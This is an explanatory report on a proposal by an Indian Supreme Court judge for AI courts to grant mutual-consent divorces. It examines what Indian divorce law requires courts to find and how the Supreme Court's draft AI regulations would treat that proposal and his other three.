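# The proposal for AI courts to decide mutual-consent divorces in India

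## What Justice Bagchi proposed in Jabalpur

On 21 November 2026 Joymalya Bagchi, a judge of the Supreme Court of India, proposed that the country set up AI courts, open around the clock, for mutual-consent divorces. In these divorces, husband and wife apply together and neither has to prove that the other did anything wrong. In the same speech he proposed three other uses of AI: handling requests for early hearings, giving the routine directions that move a case along, and showing judges a predicted outcome in some disputes before the lawyers begin to argue. He also said that AI should help judges, not replace them. It isn't clear how that limit fits with the proposal for AI courts, and the press reports of the speech are consistent with two quite different ideas of what an "AI court" would be.

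Justice Bagchi came to the Supreme Court in March 2025, after more than a decade as a High Court judge, mostly in Calcutta. He made the proposal at the first JusTech National Conclave, a conference on technology and access to justice that Dharmashastra National Law University organised in Jabalpur, in the central state of Madhya Pradesh. Bar and Bench's *DNLU, Jabalpur to host ‘JUSTECH’ National Conclave* (2026), an advance notice on a legal news site, listed him as the morning's chief guest, speaking on the difficulties of bringing AI into judicial decision-making. The university planned a livestream on YouTube, but the accounts in circulation are short news stories that quote him a sentence or two at a time, so interpreting the proposal depends heavily on single phrases.

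### How the courts fit together

India has a single hierarchy of courts, with the Supreme Court in New Delhi at the top. Below it are 25 High Courts, each covering one or more states or territories, and below each High Court are the district trial courts, where most cases begin. Family courts are the trial courts for divorce, custody and maintenance (financial support for a spouse or child). Where an area has no family court, the ordinary district court hears these cases. All other courts must follow the Supreme Court's rulings on points of law.

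A High Court also supervises the trial courts under it, but it can more easily change how they work than what they decide. In December 2026, the Madhya Pradesh High Court allowed family courts to use video conferencing in mutual-consent divorces, according to Singh (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Jagran. In an earlier case, the Uttaranchal High Court refused a spouse's request to order the family court to grant a divorce the couple had filed for jointly. SCC Online's *No higher Court can direct a subordinate court to pass judgment* (2019) gives the reason in its title. The Supreme Court has broader powers, including a special constitutional power to do "complete justice" in a case before it. In a judgment about that power, the Supreme Court of India (2023) mentioned a 2015 order in which two of its judges had themselves dissolved a marriage by mutual consent.

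That is rare, though. A couple who agree to divorce ordinarily go before a family court judge, several levels below the Supreme Court, where Justice Bagchi sits. His proposal on early hearings, by contrast, concerns the Supreme Court and the High Courts.

### The four proposals

Roy (2026), in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*, quoted Justice Bagchi as wanting to "hive off the mutual divorce cases and have 24/7 AI divorce courts". He expected this to make justice easier to access, with "no wastage of valuable human resources on completely non-adjudicatory exercises".

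A couple seeking a mutual-consent divorce normally goes to court twice. They open the case with a joint request, the first motion. After a waiting period, usually six months, they make a second motion asking for the decree, the formal order that ends the marriage. To adjudicate is to decide a question by applying the law to the facts, usually because two sides disagree about the answer. Justice Bagchi seems to think that a couple who agree leave the judge nothing to decide, so the hearing uses up a judge's time on paperwork. But Indian law requires the court to satisfy itself of certain things before it grants the decree, so "completely" is a strong word.

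Justice Bagchi next proposed that AI handle early-hearing applications, which ask a court to take a case before its turn, in the Supreme Court and the High Courts. He said: "This should be completely taken away from the human agency." By Roy's account, he had in mind tools that would weigh how long the case has been pending, the best timeline for disposing of it, "age" (which could mean the litigant's or the case's) and other considerations, including whether the case involves women, and then decide the request. That description includes no role for a judge, although the decision also affects litigants in other cases, since every case that moves up the list pushes others down.

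He also wanted AI to take on procedural directions. These small orders prepare a case for hearing by setting when a party must file an affidavit (a sworn written statement), whether it can have more time, and what must be in place beforehand. Roy listed these kinds of direction but did not quote Bagchi on them or report whether a party who was refused more time could take the request to a judge.

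The fourth proposal deals with contested cases. Justice Bagchi suggested that AI produce a predicted verdict in three classes of dispute: cheque dishonour, land acquisition and commercial claims to recover money. In cheque dishonour, a bank refuses to pay a cheque, usually because the account is short of money, and in India the person who wrote it can face criminal prosecution. In land acquisition, the state takes private land, and the owner often contests the compensation. The judge would have the prediction before the lawyers began. "Let the argument start from there," Justice Bagchi said. The judge clearly stays and the lawyers still argue, but the side that the prediction goes against would presumably have to begin by explaining why it is wrong. Justice Manmohan, a colleague on the Supreme Court, had gone further a year before and said that AI could decide routine cheque cases outright,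 the Free Press Journal (2025) reported.

All four share one idea, which Roy summarised as moving routine and predictable cases, governed by settled legal principles, away from human judges. The reason was pendency, the backlog of undecided cases. "We are sitting on a pile of over five crore cases," Justice Bagchi said, meaning more than 50 million. He did not believe that the courts could deliver timely justice with their present staff and buildings unless AI changed the way they work. His figure is sound, if anything a little low. The German broadcaster DW puts the number at about 55 million, from the Supreme Court down to the district courts. The figure is a good argument for doing something, but a weaker one for starting with mutual-consent divorces, because it covers every kind of case, including criminal trials, and does not show how many are divorces of this kind or how much of judges'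 time they take.

### The limits he set

In the same speech, Justice Bagchi warned against letting AI itself decide cases, rather than having it help a judge decide. *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal* (Kumar, 2026) quotes him in English: "What we need is AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication." The article appeared on Gulte, a site that mostly covers films and politics, so the exact wording should be treated with a little caution. The substance is more reliable, because a Hindi report from the day of the speech (Jagran, 2026) has him making much the same point: AI may come into the courtroom, but it should not sit in the judge's chair.

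He had raised this theme before. Lokmat Times' *Tech can assist the justice system but can never replace justice itself* takes its title from remarks he made at a memorial lecture in January 2026. There he defended SUPACE, a research tool the Supreme Court had built for its judges, arguing that it leaves the human part of deciding cases intact. He probably still held that view in November, since he had not said otherwise.

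The other speakers in Jabalpur emphasised the limit more than the proposals. *Access to a chatbot is not access to justice* (Roy, 2026) covered the session in which Justice Bagchi took part, "Algorithmic Justice in the Driver's Seat". Rajshekhar Rao, a Senior Advocate (a rank that Indian courts give to leading lawyers), accepted that AI could make courts more efficient and take over routine legal work, but he had no doubt about who belonged in the driver's seat: "It is the judge." He described adjudication as weighing competing claims, assessing evidence, interpreting the law, applying it to the facts and exercising discretion. An agreed divorce requires little of this if both spouses mean what they have signed, so Rao's description may support Justice Bagchi's case more than Rao intended. But a judge who suspects that one spouse does not mean it still has to assess evidence.

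S Gurukrishna Kumar, another Senior Advocate on the panel, worried about bias and cited an Amazon recruitment tool that reportedly favoured men because the company had trained it largely on men's résumés. He was willing to let AI help courts identify urgent cases, which is close to the proposal on early hearings, but he wanted judges to keep the discretion.

*Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field?* (Pratap and Nath, 2026) reports that Alpesh Kogje, the Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, proposed a more modest set of tools, none of which would decide anything. He would start at the filing counter, where AI would register new cases and check the papers. He also suggested tools to help people find the right court and assemble their documents, a digital link between legal aid offices, prisons, police stations and courts so that accused people do not go without a lawyer,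 and software that groups similar cases so that judges can decide them together. He was as concerned about delay as Justice Bagchi was, and spoke of prisoners who spend years in custody awaiting trial and of property disputes that outlive the people who began them.

### A speech and nothing more

Justice Bagchi made the proposal in a university talk, and he did not present it as Supreme Court policy. It is not legally binding, because a Supreme Court judge makes binding law by deciding cases.

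Several bodies would have to act before any of this happened. Parliament wrote the divorce statutes, and state governments set up family courts after consulting the High Court. The Supreme Court and each High Court control their own lists of cases, so judges could probably advance the proposal on early hearings furthest on their own. Press coverage in the two weeks after the speech reported no court or ministry taking up any of the four proposals. The Madhya Pradesh order on video conferencing was the closest in subject, but it does not involve AI.

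Officials were already cautious about AI in courts. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, published *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), whose subtitle calls technology "not a Substitute for Judgement". In March the Chief Justice of India said that pronouncing judgments "must remain firmly in human hands", according to Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026). At about the same time, the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford found that Indian courts were using AI mainly to save time on routine tasks. The Supreme Court published draft Regulations on AI in courts for comment in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. Under the text in Allahabad High Court's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), they would apply to the Supreme Court only from a date that the Chief Justice of India announces.

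### Two readings of "AI court"

On one reading of the speech, the AI checks the papers of a couple seeking a mutual-consent divorce, confirms that they agree and issues the decree without a judge ever seeing the file. On the other, the AI takes in the documents, identifies what is missing, sets dates and drafts the order, which a judge then reads and signs.

Much of what Justice Bagchi said about divorce suggests that the AI would issue the decree. To "hive off" a class of cases is to take them out of the ordinary courts. Judges don't sit overnight, so a court that really worked 24 hours a day would have to do without them for at least part of the time, though a couple could file at night and get a judge's signature the next day. The aim of wasting no "human resources" on these cases also suggests leaving people out. Roy understood him this way and wrote of a transfer from human judges to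 "AI adjudication", but that phrase is the reporter's summary, not a quotation.

The evidence that a judge would still have to sign off on these divorces comes mostly from the limits Justice Bagchi set on AI, because a court in which software grants divorces looks very much like one in which AI has replaced the judge. Kumar's milder account says AI could "help manage" routine procedures in these cases, but this is again a reporter's interpretation.

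Justice Bagchi's two positions may be consistent. His limit applied to AI-driven adjudication, and he had just called consent divorces non-adjudicatory. If they involve no adjudication, an AI could issue the decree without crossing that limit. His remark about the judge's chair is harder to reconcile with this reading, unless he thought the chair, too, was only for contested cases.

The wording makes it seem somewhat more likely that AI would issue the decree. A judge who must read and sign every file still spends some time on it, and Justice Bagchi wanted no judicial time wasted. But one spoken sentence is weak evidence, and no report has him saying whether a judge would sign, which would settle the matter. A week later, D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, gave his own rule for AI in the courts, which IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026)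 quoted: "A human being decides and signs." Justice Bagchi may well agree. His case for AI divorce courts needs the claim that consent divorces are "completely non-adjudicatory" only if he doesn't, and whether that claim is true depends on what Indian divorce law requires a court to do.

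## What a court must find before granting a mutual-consent divorce

Before granting a mutual-consent divorce, an Indian court must find that both spouses agree freely, and higher courts have cancelled decrees where a judge took the agreement for granted. Justice Bagchi is therefore legally wrong to call the process "completely non-adjudicatory". But much of the work is checking dates and papers, and he is right that this takes little legal skill. Less of the work needs a judge than one would expect from the amount of case law.

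### The text of the statute

The main statute is the *Hindu Marriage Act* (1955), which covers Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs. For its first two decades, a spouse who wanted a divorce usually had to prove that the other was at fault. A 1974 committee on the status of women complained that this often led to perjury, and recommended divorce by mutual consent so that couples whose marriages had broken down could end them "honourably". Parliament added section 13B, which allows such divorces, in 1976. The Delhi High Court quoted the committee at length in *Upinder Kaur Malhotra v. Capt Teghjeet Singh Malhotra* (2025).

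Under section 13B, the couple's petition, filed as their first motion, must state that they have lived separately for at least a year, have not been able to live together and have agreed to end the marriage. Both must join in a second motion between six and eighteen months after filing. If the petition has not been withdrawn, the court hears the couple and makes "such inquiry as it thinks fit". If it is satisfied that a marriage took place and that the statements in the petition are true, it "shall" pass a divorce decree, which ends the marriage that day.

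The word "shall" supports Justice Bagchi's position, because a judge who has made the necessary findings can't refuse a divorce on the ground that it seems unwise. The words about inquiry support it less, because someone has to decide how thoroughly to inquire into each case, which may take anything from two questions to an afternoon.

Section 23 adds conditions for every case under the Act, "whether defended or not". The court must satisfy itself that nobody obtained either spouse's consent by force, fraud or undue influence. It must also rule out collusion, improper delay and any other legal reason for refusing. In a joint petition, collusion presumably covers a couple deceiving the court together, for instance by inventing the date they separated. The court must grant the decree if it is satisfied on all these points, "but not otherwise".

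The same section requires the court to make "every endeavour" to reconcile the couple where the circumstances of the case allow it. Parliament exempted several grounds of divorce from this duty, including incurable mental illness and a seven-year disappearance, but not mutual consent. The court can adjourn for up to fifteen days and send the couple to a person chosen by them or by the court, who tries to reconcile them and reports back on whether reconciliation is possible.

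The Family Courts Act, 1984 also requires the court to help and persuade the parties to reach a settlement. A settlement need not be a reconciliation, since a couple can agree on who keeps the flat and still divorce. When there are young children, the Hindu Marriage Act lets the court make the arrangements it thinks just for their custody, maintenance and education, following the children's wishes where possible. The parents' agreement doesn't settle every interest in the case, because the children are not parties to the petition.

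### A timeline, with and without the waiting period

Suppose a couple separate on 1 January 2025 and file their petition on 10 January 2026, a year and nine days later. They can make the second motion from 10 July 2026 until 10 July 2027. If the judge hears them on the first available day and has no doubts, they are divorced a little over eighteen months after they separated.

A court that sat all night could not bring that date forward, because the six months come from the statute and not from a shortage of judges. What can bring it forward is a waiver. In *Amardeep Singh v. Harveen Kaur* (2017), which concerned a couple who had lived apart for more than eight years, the Supreme Court held that the six-month period was "directory" and not "mandatory", meaning that a court may depart from it for good reason. The judges named four things to consider:

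- whether the year of separation and the further six months had both passed before the first motion;
- whether all efforts at reconciliation had failed, with no likelihood that more would succeed;
- whether the couple had genuinely settled alimony, custody and anything else between them;
- whether waiting would only prolong their agony.

A couple can apply for the waiver one week after the first motion, which is 17 January 2026 in the example. If the judge granted it and heard the second motion the same day, the decree would come 174 days earlier than without a waiver.

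This couple, however, had been apart for barely a year when they filed, and the first consideration is whether a couple has been apart for eighteen months. To meet it, they would have had to wait until 1 July 2026 to file and until 8 July to apply for the waiver. That would have saved them two days compared with a couple who filed in January and simply waited. If the first consideration is treated as a strict condition, the waiver is almost useless to anyone who files promptly.

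Two courts read it that way in a case with nearly the same dates, *Amit Kumar v. Suman Beniwal*, which the Supreme Court of India decided in 2021. The couple, both government officers, had lived together for three days in September 2020 and filed for divorce just over a year later. The family court refused the waiver because eighteen months had not passed, and the High Court held that it had had "no option". The Supreme Court reversed both. It said the four considerations were only examples and listed eight more, including how long the spouses had lived together, whether they had children and whether they had reached their settlement without pressure. It added that judges should not read a judgment like a statute, with "pedantic rigidity". It then granted the divorce itself, ten weeks after the couple had filed.

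The lower courts wrongly treated the four considerations as a checklist, as simple software would. A court must waive the waiting period if a couple meet all four, the Supreme Court said, but it can't refuse a waiver just because they don't. This rule would suit a system that approved the clear cases and sent the rest to a judge. Even the approvals would involve some judgement, since someone has to decide whether a settlement is genuine and whether reconciliation is hopeless.

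### Waiving the year of separation

In *Sureshta Devi v. Om Prakash* (1991), the Supreme Court of India listed a year of separation among the requirements for filing a joint petition. But in December 2025, a three-judge full bench of the Delhi High Court held in *Shiksha Kumari v. Santosh Kumar* that a court could waive this period as well.

The judges relied on section 14 of the Act, which bars divorce petitions in the first year of marriage except in cases of "exceptional hardship" to the petitioner or "exceptional depravity" in the other spouse. Because section 13B opens with "Subject to the provisions of this Act", they applied the exception to joint petitions too. They also held that a court could waive both the one-year separation period and the six-month waiting period in the same case, considering each separately, and make the divorce effective at once.

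Couples who file early must show hardship or depravity, and the court must weigh a list of considerations from an earlier Delhi case, including the spouses' maturity, the absence of coercion and whether the petition is frivolous. In Delhi, software can therefore no longer safely reject an early petition on its date alone, because the couple may have a case for hardship.

The ruling binds courts in Delhi but not in other states, though two benches of the Rajasthan High Court had already accepted that courts could waive the year. SCC Online (2026) reported in January that a court had waived the year for a couple who had never lived together, and the Delhi High Court (2026) applied the ruling again in March.

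The full bench also made an admission that supports Justice Bagchi. Unless the marriage is less than a year old, the judges wrote, a court has no real way to check how long the couple have been apart. The spouses' joint word is enough, and verification is "all but illusive". *Sureshta Devi* had already made separation hard to check by defining it as not living as husband and wife, so spouses who share a home may qualify and spouses with two homes may not. A computer would do no worse than a judge on this requirement if both have to take the couple's word.

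The same judges insisted that the "essential ingredient" of section 13B was consent, not the timelines. They also acknowledged the argument that waiving the year apart may make it easier for relatives or others to push a couple into a divorce that one of them doesn't want. Checking consent well therefore becomes more important as courts waive the timelines more readily.

### Consent on the day of the decree

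In *Sureshta Devi*, the Supreme Court held that both spouses' consent must last until the divorce decree and that either spouse can withdraw it alone. A husband and wife in Himachal Pradesh had filed for divorce on 8 January 1985 after about an hour's discussion, and the court recorded their statements the next day. Within a week, the wife asked it to dismiss the petition, alleging that her husband had pressured and threatened her and that she had not been allowed to consult her relatives. The High Court found that she had consented freely and ruled that she could not withdraw. The Supreme Court set the divorce aside without disturbing the finding of free consent, because she had withdrawn her consent before the decree. The judges regarded the waiting period as time to reflect and take advice, which would be pointless if spouses could not withdraw consent after filing.

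Whoever decides the case must therefore ask about consent again at the end, even if the papers from the first motion are perfect. An online system could easily ask twice, but a spouse's silence is harder to handle, which was the problem in the Supreme Court of India's *Smruti Pahariya v. Sanjay Pahariya* (2009).

The Pahariyas filed jointly in Mumbai in May 2007, using the same lawyer. They missed both counselling sessions the family court arranged. When the six-month waiting period ended, the husband texted the lawyer that he could not attend, then missed two more court dates. A courier failed to deliver the summons, and a court officer pasted a notice outside his door. The court set the next hearing for 10 December. On 5 December, however, the wife asked the court to take up the case that day, and it granted the divorce in the husband's absence, presuming that he still consented.

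The Bombay High Court set the decree aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. A court cannot infer consent from absence, even when the absent spouse has never withdrawn the petition. The judges called mutual consent a "jurisdictional fact", meaning that a court has no power to act without it, and wanted "tangible materials" showing that it existed. An online divorce service that sent a spouse two reminders and treated no reply as agreement would make the same error as the family court.

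The Supreme Court also criticised the family court for failing to show the "human approach" that the Family Courts Act was meant to encourage. This is weak evidence against using AI, because the phrase came from a 1970s Law Commission report that recommended handling family cases less like ordinary lawsuits, and the Court was criticising a human judge.

In *Malhotra*, a family court inferred mutual consent from the fact that both spouses wanted the marriage to end. The husband had sued for divorce on the ground of cruelty, and the wife had sued him for adultery and cruelty. After five years, the court also noted that they had long lived apart and that neither would return. It concluded that everything section 13B required was present "except the form", and divorced them by mutual consent on its own initiative. The High Court set this aside in September 2025. Two people can each want a divorce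 without agreeing to one, because they may disagree about the terms, and this couple had never jointly agreed to anything. The judges wrote that ending a marriage is not a "ministerial act", meaning a routine official task that requires no judgement, and that a court can't reduce it to ticking off statutory ingredients without genuine consent.

That is the closest any of these courts came to answering Justice Bagchi, though they were not discussing AI and the Malhotras did not both agree to divorce. The case also shows a risk of automation, because the family court's file matched a consent divorce on nearly every point even though consent was missing.

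The Supreme Court has sometimes granted a divorce even though one spouse had withdrawn consent, using its special power to do complete justice. It did so in *Anil Kumar Jain v. Maya Jain* (2009), where the wife had accepted valuable property as part of the agreement before withdrawing her consent. It said no other court could do this. In its 2023 judgment on the same power, it confirmed that it can also dispense with the second motion, which a family court can't do.

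None of these cases shows how often consent fails. The large majority of couples probably both appear, confirm that they agree and get their divorce, and their cases don't lead to Supreme Court judgments. The rules on hearing couples are also becoming less strict. According to Singh, the Madhya Pradesh High Court's December 2026 decision on video conferencing would also let a parent or sibling appear in a spouse's place. The judge may then never see the spouse, and the relative on the screen could be the person pressuring the spouse to agree.

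### Marriages under other laws

The Special Marriage Act, 1954 governs civil marriages, including those between people of different religions. Its section on mutual consent is almost identical to section 13B, and the courts interpret the two together. The Delhi High Court (2026) also drew on the full bench's reasoning in a case under this Act. Trial judges have not always known how far their powers go. In a case that reached the Calcutta High Court, the trial judge had declined to waive the six-month waiting period, believing that only the Supreme Court could.

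For Christians, the Divorce Act, 1869 requires two years' separation instead of one, though the Kerala High Court has reduced this to one year. The Parsi Marriage and Divorce Act, 1936 requires a year apart and a finding that nobody obtained consent by force or fraud, but no second motion six months later. Muslim couples can end a marriage by agreement, known as *mubarat*, without going to court, and may then ask a family court to declare that they are divorced. The Hindu Marriage Act also preserves some Hindu communities' customary divorces by consent. A single AI divorce court would need several sets of rules, and for some couples it would do little more than record an existing divorce.

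### If the decree is wrong

A spouse who says she never agreed to the divorce may find it hard to get a hearing. The Hindu Marriage Act allows ninety days to appeal against a decree, but the Family Courts Act bars appeals against decrees that a family court passed with the parties' consent. Ordinary civil law has a similar rule. In *Pushpa Devi Bhagat v. Rajinder Singh* (2006), a tenancy dispute, the Supreme Court of India held that a party who disputes a consent decree must go back to the court that made it. If the same approach applied to an AI court, the spouse would have to return to the system that had wrongly found that she consented, unless the rules let a judge hear her case.

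The bar on appeals doesn't apply if there was no consent, but someone has to check for consent even when the decree is labelled as a mutual-consent divorce. Mrs Malhotra first tried to appeal in the ordinary way, but the High Court's registry, the office that receives filings, objected that a decree under section 13B could not be appealed. She then had to invoke the High Court's general power to supervise lower courts before a judge ordered the registry to treat her case as an appeal. The decree was reversed fourteen months after the family court issued it, and the reversal only sent both contested petitions back to that court for a fresh decision.

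Either spouse may have remarried before a court cancels the divorce. Divorced people can lawfully remarry once the time for appeal has run out, or immediately if there is no right of appeal, so the rule that makes consent decrees final also appears to remove the ninety-day wait. If a court later cancels the divorce, the first marriage may never have ended. Under the Hindu Marriage Act, a marriage is void if either party has a living husband or wife, and the penalties for bigamy apply. A person who relied on a court's decree would have a strong defence to a bigamy charge, but the new marriage would still be in doubt. The Act treats children of a void marriage as legitimate but gives them rights only in their parents' property.

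### Which findings need judgement

The table sets out what the Hindu Marriage Act and case law require. An AI system would have to recognise the hard cases in the right-hand column and pass them to a judge.

| What the court must find or decide | Fact or date, or judgement? | Where it gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| A marriage took place | Fact, from a certificate or other proof | An unregistered marriage can be valid, so there may be no certificate |
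| Both spouses filed together and nobody has withdrawn | Fact, from the court's own record | Somebody else may have signed for a spouse |
| The couple have lived apart for a year and could not live together | Fact and date, largely on the couple's word | A couple may ask the court to waive the year |
| The second motion falls between six and eighteen months after filing | Date | A couple may ask the court to waive the six months |
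| Both still agree on the day of the decree | Fact, if each gives a clear answer | A spouse is absent, silent or hesitant |
| Both agree freely | Judgement | Every case, since the papers may look the same either way |
| Reconciliation is not possible | Judgement, often with a counsellor's report | The spouses give different accounts |
| The arrangements for children are just | Judgement | The parents' bargain may not suit the child |
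| A waiting period should be waived | Judgement | The couple meet some of the considerations but not others |

If a couple has no children and does not request a waiver, the court must make two judgements, whether both spouses consent freely and whether they might reconcile. Section 23 makes these part of every case, though a judge may settle both in a few minutes and the answers are probably obvious for most couples. The decree also changes the couple's legal status, which the draft Regulations count as adjudication.

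## Whether Indian court rules would let AI decide

The Supreme Court's draft rules on AI would not let software grant a divorce on its own. They would also ban predicted verdicts, though less firmly. They would probably let a judge sign a decree that software had prepared, as long as the judge examined the case rather than just approving the result. The draft isn't in force, but existing law already requires a judge to decide divorces.

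Justice Bagchi presumably knows the draft well. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) lists him as a member of the Supreme Court's AI Committee, which released it, alongside Justices P.S. Narasimha and K.V. Viswanathan. His membership doesn't show which clauses he supported, and he may want some changed. But he is unlikely to have overlooked the rules that a court without judges would break. It is therefore somewhat more likely that he expects a judge to sign than it would seem from his speech alone.

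### Where the draft stands

The committee published the draft on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July (Supreme Court of India, 2026). No final version seems to have followed. On 24 November, three days after the Jabalpur speech, Jagran's Hindi report on AI in Indian courts (2026) still called the rules a draft.

Even a final version of the rules might reach family courts slowly. The Chief Justice of each High Court would choose when the rules took effect in the courts below it, and could set different dates for different provisions. For a time, the rules could bind family courts in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

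### Whether a consent divorce counts as adjudication

Justice Bagchi argued for moving these divorces to AI on the grounds that they are "completely non-adjudicatory". Regulation 3 of the draft suggests otherwise. It defines adjudication as a court's application of law to facts to determine a party's rights, liabilities, status or obligations, and gives the disposal of petitions as an example. A divorce decree disposes of a petition and changes the marital status of both parties, and the definition does not require them to disagree.

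Several rules follow from that classification. Under regulation 4, only judicial officers can finally determine questions of law and fact, and AI may only assist them. Regulation 20, which lists absolute prohibitions, bars any "judicial outcome" that comes from an algorithm alone or rests solely on AI-generated information. A judicial outcome includes any order and any finding of fact, so the ban covers both the divorce decree and the finding that a couple have lived apart for a year. The regulation also bars AI from adjudicating without a human-in-the-loop, meaning a person who must review the output and make the final decision, and it allows no authority to relax these prohibitions.

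The draft regulations may not cover simple software. They apply only to AI, which they define as a system that infers, learns and generates decisions or predictions from data. This leaves out ordinary software, such as a program that subtracts one date from another. Someone could therefore argue that the regulations don't cover a simple program that grants a divorce whenever both spouses have ticked the right boxes. The committee is very unlikely to have intended that result, and the divorce statutes would rule out such a program anyway.

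### What the judge's signature would have to mean

The draft could allow an AI to prepare the decree if a judge signed it. The court would need written approval to use the tool and would have to tell the couple it was using it. It is less clear how closely the judge would have to check the AI's work, because the draft sets no minimum procedure.

Suppose the software gives the judge a one-page summary saying that the marriage certificate is valid, the couple have lived apart for fourteen months, both said yes on video, and the settlement looks complete. The judge reads it, has no doubts and signs in thirty seconds. The judge has made the final decision, but knew nothing about the couple except what the AI reported. That looks like an outcome resting solely on AI-generated information, which regulation 20 forbids. It also falls short of the "independent judicial evaluation" that the regulation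 requires for any AI output on such a question. If the judge also watches the recordings or asks the spouses a few questions, the judge has something else to rely on.

On this reading, a judge must look at some of the original material in every case. The rule is sensible, but following it takes up the judicial time that Justice Bagchi wanted to save.

Regulation 8 makes this slightly less clear. It tells officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets them skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. It can't override regulation 20, so a judge shouldn't be able to rely on this exception when granting a divorce. A court with many cases might still be tempted to skip verification by pasting the same reasons into every file.

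The draft also restricts how far AI could help with the two judgements every consent divorce requires: whether both spouses agree freely and whether they might reconcile. Regulation 20 bans using AI to score the credibility of parties. A tool that rated how likely a wife was to mean what she said would probably break that rule, even if a judge made the final decision. The regulation also bans using AI to predict the future conduct of parties, which seems to cover estimating whether a couple will get back together. Software could still point out that a settlement leaves one spouse with no home and no income, because that describes the document rather than scoring a person.

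Enforcement would be fairly weak. A party harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that had used the system, and the AI Committee could suspend the tool, but the draft doesn't make the resulting decree void. Existing case law may be stricter. Mrudula and Harikrishnan's *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* quotes a 2026 Supreme Court ruling, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank*, which held that a decision based on fake, hallucinated material "is no decision at all". The ruling dealt with invented precedents. If courts extended it to invented facts, a decree based on a statement that a spouse never made might have no legal effect, and anyone who had remarried relying on it might still be legally married to their first spouse.

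### Early hearings and procedural directions

The draft is less clear about whether a request for an early hearing counts as adjudication or administrative work. It gives the disposal of "applications" as an example of adjudication, and an early-hearing request is an application. But it lists scheduling as administrative work, and regulation 19 expressly allows AI to help with "docket prioritisation". The request is probably better read as administrative, because a place in the queue isn't itself a right, liability, status or obligation.

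The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, told the committee that automated listing of urgent cases can substantially affect litigants' rights even when the rules classify it as administrative, LiveLaw reported. For example, a tenant who faces eviction on Friday but gets a hearing next month has more or less lost.

Whichever label applies, the draft doesn't allow what Justice Bagchi described, a decision "completely taken away from the human agency". Regulation 19 requires officers to supervise and verify permitted uses of AI. Regulation 40 lets the officer in charge reject any output, and regulation 16 bars AI from replacing humans in decision-making. An exception for administrative tools comes closest to his idea. Staff would not have to verify each output before using it if the AI Secretariat had certified the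 tool as reliable. The Secretariat is the office of court officials and experts that would support each AI committee. Under this exception, an officer overseeing a system that ranked thousands of requests could leave most of them unread.

AI may handle some procedural directions but not others. It may generate standard notices and propose hearing dates. It may not refuse a party more time to file an affidavit, because the refusal is an order and may keep evidence out of the case. Regulation 20 covers "any judgment, order, or finding", with no exception for minor ones. A judge could accept the AI's suggestion but would have to make the order.

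Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) raises a further problem, which the draft leaves open, of how automated listing would fit with the Chief Justice's power as Master of the Roster to decide which judges hear which cases. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate the Observer interviewed, traced this power to the Supreme Court's own rules and long-standing convention, so the Court could presumably adjust it without amending the Constitution.

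### The weaker ban on predicted verdicts

Regulation 16 of the draft, headed "Presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption", mostly pushes courts towards AI. It would require every court to look actively for chances to use AI and to give written reasons for refusing it. But a proviso limits this rule by stating that AI assisting the courts "shall not be deployed for dispute-outcome prediction". This would clearly ban showing a judge the likely result before argument.

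Regulation 20 doesn't repeat the ban. It prohibits predicting the conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses and lawyers, but a predicted verdict forecasts what the judge will do. This matters because regulation 56 lets the Chief Justice relax any provision for a particular court, AI system or set of circumstances, except the prohibitions in regulation 20. The relaxation must not violate the "general principles" in Chapter II of the draft, which includes regulation 16.

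So whether a Chief Justice could permit predicted verdicts depends on whether the ban is one of those principles. A lawyer arguing for permission would say that the principle is adopting AI responsibly, as the heading puts it, and that the ban is only a detail. The committee specifically ruled out relaxing regulation 20 and could have done the same for all of Chapter II, but it didn't. If that argument is right, a trial in one commercial court, with written reasons, would be lawful.

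The opposing argument seems stronger. Chapter II is titled "General Principles", and regulation 17 refers to the "other general principles set out in this Chapter", which suggests that the committee regarded each regulation there as a principle. It would also be strange to say that a Chief Justice respects a regulation while authorising exactly what it forbids. A Chief Justice could use regulation 56 to shorten a deadline or simplify an approval, but probably not to lift this ban, though the wording is loose enough that someone might try.

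The committee could avoid the argument by changing the text before it becomes final. It could move the ban into regulation 20, or it could delete the ban, as Justice Bagchi may prefer. Without the ban, the rule on independent evaluation would still apply. Judges could read a prediction and then decide for themselves, though telling the lawyers to start from the prediction would make that harder.

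Litigants would also have less protection, because the special complaint procedure covers only uses that regulation 20 prohibits. A company that lost its case after the judge saw an unlawful prediction would have to appeal or use another ordinary remedy.

The table applies the draft to each proposal, with the two versions of the divorce court on separate rows.

| Proposal | Adjudicatory or administrative? | What the draft would allow | What it would forbid | Could a Chief Justice relax the ban? |
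|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grants the divorce without a judge | Adjudicatory: it determines status | AI could check papers and prepare documents | The decree itself, and any finding of fact by AI alone | No (regulation 20) |
| AI prepares the decree and a judge signs | Adjudicatory | Yes, if the judge evaluates the case independently | Relying solely on the AI's account; scoring a spouse's credibility | No (regulation 20) |
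| AI decides early-hearing requests | Probably administrative | AI could rank requests under an officer's supervision | Removing people from the decision | Probably not (regulations 4 and 16, both in Chapter II) |
| AI gives procedural directions | Mixed | Notices, proposed dates and draft directions | Orders made by AI alone, such as refusing more time | No, for orders (regulation 20) |
| AI shows the judge a predicted verdict | An aid to adjudication | Legal research and summaries of the file | Forecasting the outcome | Probably not, but arguable (regulation 16) |

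### What lawyers objected to

The Advocates-on-Record Association asked the Supreme Court to keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards were in place. It also questioned whether modern AI could meet the draft's standards. The draft requires AI to be explainable, but regulation 7 would let courts use opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny". The association called this a contradiction, arguing that nobody can meaningfully trace how a neural network reaches its output.

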